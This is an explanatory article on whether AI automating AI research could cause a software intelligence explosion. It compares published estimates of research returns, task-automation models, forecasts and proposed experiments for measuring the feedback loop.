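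Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI back for long. Big new ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never acquired good judgement, people could set directions while Claude did the rest. If setting directions were 5 percent of the work, researchers' productivity could rise up to 20-fold under Amdahl's law.

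This is a good reason to expect a considerable speed-up. But when execution is easy and compute is scarce, taste matters more. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute to test ten ideas at full scale, and one idea in ten works. If it chooses at random, it finds one improvement on average. If its researchers choose well enough that three of the ten work, it makes three times as much progress with the same chips. Agents that propose a thousand more ideas of the same average quality don't raise the success rate. Anthropic already reports having far more new ideas and projects than it can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck there.

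Small experiments can partly replace taste by ruling out bad ideas, and AI makes these experiments easier to run. Taste matters most for ideas that work only at full scale or that nobody can evaluate quickly. Neither of the two tests of judgement covers such ideas well. Anthropic's test concerns the next step in a session whose outcome is already known, while TASTE covers only proposals for safety research. In a better test, models and researchers would predict the results of a laboratory's large experiments before it runs them. Even good predictions would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because agents can keep getting better at their tasks without getting better at producing further improvements, as Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*.

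Accounts from inside OpenAI suggest that the division of labour in which people supply the judgement and AI carries out the work may already be weakening. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop", and when they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than AI at coming up with ideas.

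## How likely is a software-driven explosion on present estimates?

If AI both generates and carries out the ideas in AI research, the outcome depends on whether each improvement enables enough additional research to find the next one. Researchers try to predict this by estimating *r*, the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to speed up. Estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, so researchers disagree about whether *r* exceeds 1.

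### How researchers estimate *r*

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the standard equation for research progress reduces to a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of algorithmic efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research input}}$$

If the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months while research effort doubles every 12, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so *r* is 1.5. The method uses the record of human research to predict what AI researchers would achieve.

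In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy institute, compares the main results. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs, while Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied language models and image recognition. Tom Davidson co-wrote two 2025 Forethought reports that combine evidence from several fields. He wrote *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with Daniel Eth and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* with Thomas Houlden.

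| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Chess programs |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mostly the cost of running language models |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Image recognition |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
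| Eth and Davidson | – | 1–4 | Several fields, with adjustments |

The estimates vary partly because they cover different fields. Eth and Davidson also list a value of 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimization. Language models are the most relevant field, but the data on them cover only a short period.

The estimates also measure different things. Some track the compute needed to train a system and others the compute needed to run it. Some measure research input by the number of published papers and others by the number of staff. Counting one field's papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, while counting staff gives a new recruit the same weight as a leading scientist.

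The most important difference between the estimates is how they treat compute. Past researchers had more compute every year, but in a software explosion the supply would be fixed. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 does not account for this. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, and the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1, their estimate falls by two-thirds to about 0.6, well below the threshold. Eth and Davidson likewise cut their range from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 when they hold hardware constant.

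Davidson and Houlden built this correction into their estimate, along with several others:

| Step | Value of *r* after the step |
|---|---|
| Start with the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Count gains in ability as well as savings in compute | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Stop the compute for experiments from growing | 3 |
| Stop the largest training runs from growing | 1.7 |
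| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each step is reasonable, but its size is partly a guess. For the doubling in the second row, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The calculation would end at about 0.6 without that doubling, and at about 2.1 without the correction for the size of training runs. The published 1.2 therefore depends on large adjustments in both directions, and we can infer little from how close it is to 1.

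### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli objects to the assumption, made in most of these estimates, that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in "capability", the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in "efficiency", the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

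An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains act like growth in the number of AI workers, but if only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks without adding workers, so each task gets a smaller share of a fixed stock of chips.

The model shows how much the remaining human tasks matter. Even if AI did its tasks infinitely fast, research could not exceed this multiple of its original pace:

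$$\text{maximum speed-up} = (\text{share of tasks that still need people})^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. If half the tasks still need people, research can reach at most about 6 times its original pace. If a tenth do, the maximum is more than 360 times, partly because all the human researchers can concentrate on that tenth. Some tasks always need people in this model, but research can still accelerate without limit if the share of those tasks shrinks quickly enough.

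The two conditions are:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

The efficiency returns, *r*<sub>E</sub>, are the ratio of efficiency growth to research growth. The capability returns, *r*<sub>C</sub>, compare the growth of the human-imposed limit with the same research growth. The table gives the six inputs. The growth rates are continuous, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year.

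| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency (*g*<sub>ν</sub>) | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth in research staff (*g*<sub>R</sub>) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth in AI's time horizon (*g*<sub>h</sub>) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software (*s*) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| How quickly long tasks become rare (*k*) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

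At the baseline, capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold, and efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above it. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to keep up.

### From task lengths to automation

Nobody has published a list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the trend indirectly from METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert it into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

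It also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern often used to model incomes, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. The share of working hours in tasks longer than *T* then falls in proportion to *T*<sup>−*k*</sup>. With *k* at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. After three doublings, less than 7 percent of that work would be left for people.

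The evidence for this pattern is thin. Tadepalli fitted it to tasks on which METR had timed skilled people, and only 15 of those took longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so applying the model to projects that last weeks or months requires extrapolation. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, *k* falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work.

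A task's length is also an incomplete measure of its difficulty. Choosing between two research proposals takes far less time than carrying one out, yet recent AI systems did no better than chance at matching experts' choices. If people continue to make such judgements while AI becomes able to do longer programming jobs, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than the model predicts.

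Still, the capability result holds under some pessimistic assumptions. If no task could substitute for another (σ = 0), the baseline returns would be about 1.35, though they would fall below 1 if *k* were also at the bottom of its range.

### Why 49 percent is not a probability

To see how uncertain the answer is, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates:

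| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so an explosion occurs | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading the first row as a 49 percent chance of an explosion. The figure reflects the chosen ranges as much as the world, and someone who weighted the same studies differently would get another number.

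The efficiency input depends heavily on how its four estimates are weighted. The first uses the falling price of running models whose weights are public, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and gives a yearly rate of 1.17. The second and third use the compute needed to train language and image-recognition systems, and give 0.99 and 0.92. The fourth counts only algorithmic gains that are the same at every scale of training, and gives 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate and splits the rest equally among the other three. The efficiency returns would be about 1.4 with the first estimate alone and about 0.1 with the fourth alone.

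A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

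The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for training and experiments. It therefore overstates the chance of an explosion if experiments are a serious bottleneck. It also treats a superhuman ability to choose research directions as only a way to do a human task with fewer resources, which could understate the chance. If AI took over every task, the capability condition would no longer matter and the outcome would depend on the efficiency condition, which holds in 56 percent of draws.

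Passing the threshold might not speed up progress dramatically either. With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling would eventually take about 4 percent less time than the one before, even if AI researchers never duplicated one another's work. This would count as an intelligence explosion, but for a long time it would be hard to distinguish from steady growth.

### How large and how fast?

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much progress an explosion would bring. Forethought's forecast starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. It holds compute constant, and assumes that nobody pauses the work to understand new systems or check their safety. The simulation then draws four quantities at random:

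| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The forecast gives about a 60 percent chance that AI will make more than three years' worth of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will make more than ten years' worth. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40 and 10 percent. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, so even the smaller gain would be enormous. It would also start from systems that already match top researchers.

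But the 60 percent figure is not the chance of an intelligence explosion as defined here, because much of it comes from the initial jump in the pace of software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold speed-up in software would bring four years' worth of progress in a year even if the pace never rose again.

They separately give a 60 percent chance that progress would keep accelerating after the jump, because about 60 percent of their distribution for *r* lies above 1. In the median case, the acceleration wouldn't last long. They assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit, so an *r* that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 about a sixth of the way there.

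The distance to that limit is the least certain input. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. They then multiply that gap by between 10,000 and 10 billion to allow for better data and learning methods than the brain's. They acknowledge that these figures involve a fair amount of guesswork. The distance to the limit has little effect on the chance of three years' progress in one year, but a large effect on the chance of ten years' progress in one.

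Training time could slow the process, since the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on shorter runs. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. The August forecast hardly changed when Davidson and Houlden included retraining. That result concerns the average pace, though, and each new system would still have to finish training before it could help.

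### Can anyone trust the efficiency figures?

Every estimate of *r* depends on how fast algorithms improve. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in a personal essay for Epoch AI and found error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so researchers have to estimate trends from a handful of models. Trends based on so few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or more than 200 million.

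Ho also doubts that the figures measure what people thought they did. Tenfold yearly gains would make DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better training data account for much of the difference. In an early example, a small model that learned from a larger one kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Someone has to train the larger model first, so gains of this kind don't show how much compute a laboratory would need to surpass the best existing AI.

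The other explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when both used little training compute, and 26 times as efficient when they used 30 times more. Extending the trend to the scale of large modern models gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using a few old discoveries on ever larger computers, and that progress would stop if the computers stopped growing. But the experiments covered only small models, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude.

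These doubts affect estimates of *r* in opposite ways. Earlier estimates often assumed that efficiency triples each year. Using Ho's tenfold figure instead would roughly double *r*, while removing the gains that depend on scale would lower it, perhaps by more. Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had believed, though compute bottlenecks probably weren't strong enough to rule it out. His argument about scale matters more for a software explosion, because that scenario holds compute fixed by definition.

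### A test based on what AI adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research people would get done with a slightly better AI. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If *r* is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15 percent more research for each point.

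Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

The gain so far seems smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when trials had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they estimated for Mythos Preview, the gain is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

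This conclusion is fragile. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as Ho believes, *r* doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which a 9 percent gain would exceed. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes how much faster staff work, not how much faster research as a whole goes. If labour has only a third of the weight in research and the elasticity is 1, staff who work four times as fast increase research effort only 1.6 times, and the gain would be about 3 percent a point.

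In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that the effect of better models on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the loop. They found no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What would settle the matter?

Laboratories already hold some of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Compute for running these systems is especially poorly documented. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but laboratories publish almost nothing about the size of that share.

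Historical data can't show what would have happened with different inputs, so several researchers propose experiments:

- **Vary the model.** A laboratory could give some teams a newer model and others an older one, at random, and compare their research. This would measure the 15 percent threshold directly.
- **Vary labour and compute.** The trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose, with random amounts of each, would be cheaper if it varied AI labour instead of human labour.
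- **Rerun old discoveries at several scales.** Training models with and without each innovation would show which gains depend on growing compute. Ho wants larger versions of the existing experiments, with separate tests of better data.

The first experiment would have to be large. METR's trial with 16 developers had an uncertainty of almost 20 percentage points in either direction, too much to detect a 15 percent difference. Comparing models five points apart would help, because the threshold would then be roughly a doubling of research productivity. But a team's output over a few weeks may be a poor indicator of whether it found an important idea, and only a few companies can afford to repeat experiments at the scale of their largest models.

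Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds a reason to measure more than one laboratory. He models how much further improvement each gain produces in the next generation of AI. A value above 1 means that gains amplify themselves. If two laboratories each recover 0.7 of a gain from their own work and 0.4 from what they learn from the other, their combined value is 1.1, even though neither would reach 1 alone. Because fast progress can have causes other than self-amplification, researchers have to follow the effect of an improvement through several generations of models.

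### What researchers and forecasters expect

Until such measurements exist, people have to rely partly on judgement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, how companies would use such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

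Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. Eleven mentioned compute as a constraint and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

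Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it would require new breakthroughs. Company researchers said they had seen first-hand how earlier objections failed. Sceptics answered that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate, and some company researchers acknowledged that people who share their view are more likely to take such jobs. Both explanations are plausible, so neither group's view can be dismissed.

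The interviews are useful for the reasons participants gave, but they don't reliably measure how common each view is, because the sample was not random and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues also defined automated research broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. AI has since met that standard, so participants' agreement that it would do so is little evidence about whether an explosion is likely.

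Numerical forecasts ask about several different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | More than three years' progress in one year | AI has fully automated AI research | About 60% |
| Ho | 100,000-fold software progress in one year | AI has automated AI research | About 15% |
| Experts in a 2025 METR pilot study | Growth in effective compute triples by 2029 | None | 20% |
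| Superforecasters in the same study | The same | None | 8% |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic | An AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | None | 60% |

Cunningham and colleagues report the last three. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Tripling the growth of effective compute for a year is about the same as making three years' progress in one. Someone who accepted Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, and expected such growth only after full automation, would agree with METR's experts if they thought full automation had a one in three chance of happening in time, and with the superforecasters if they thought the chance was about one in eight.

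The METR forecasts date from August 2025, before METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been. That finding is about test scores at one company, not effective compute, but it makes a tripling by 2029 seem more likely than it did to the forecasters.

Clark's forecast covers only automation, not what would follow. Multiplying his 60 percent by Ho's 15 percent gives a 9 percent chance of a 100,000-fold explosion soon after 2028. Using 40 percent instead, the top of Davidson's range for an explosion of that size, gives 24 percent. Both results may be too high for that date, because the first AI able to build its own successor might do so slowly and at great expense.
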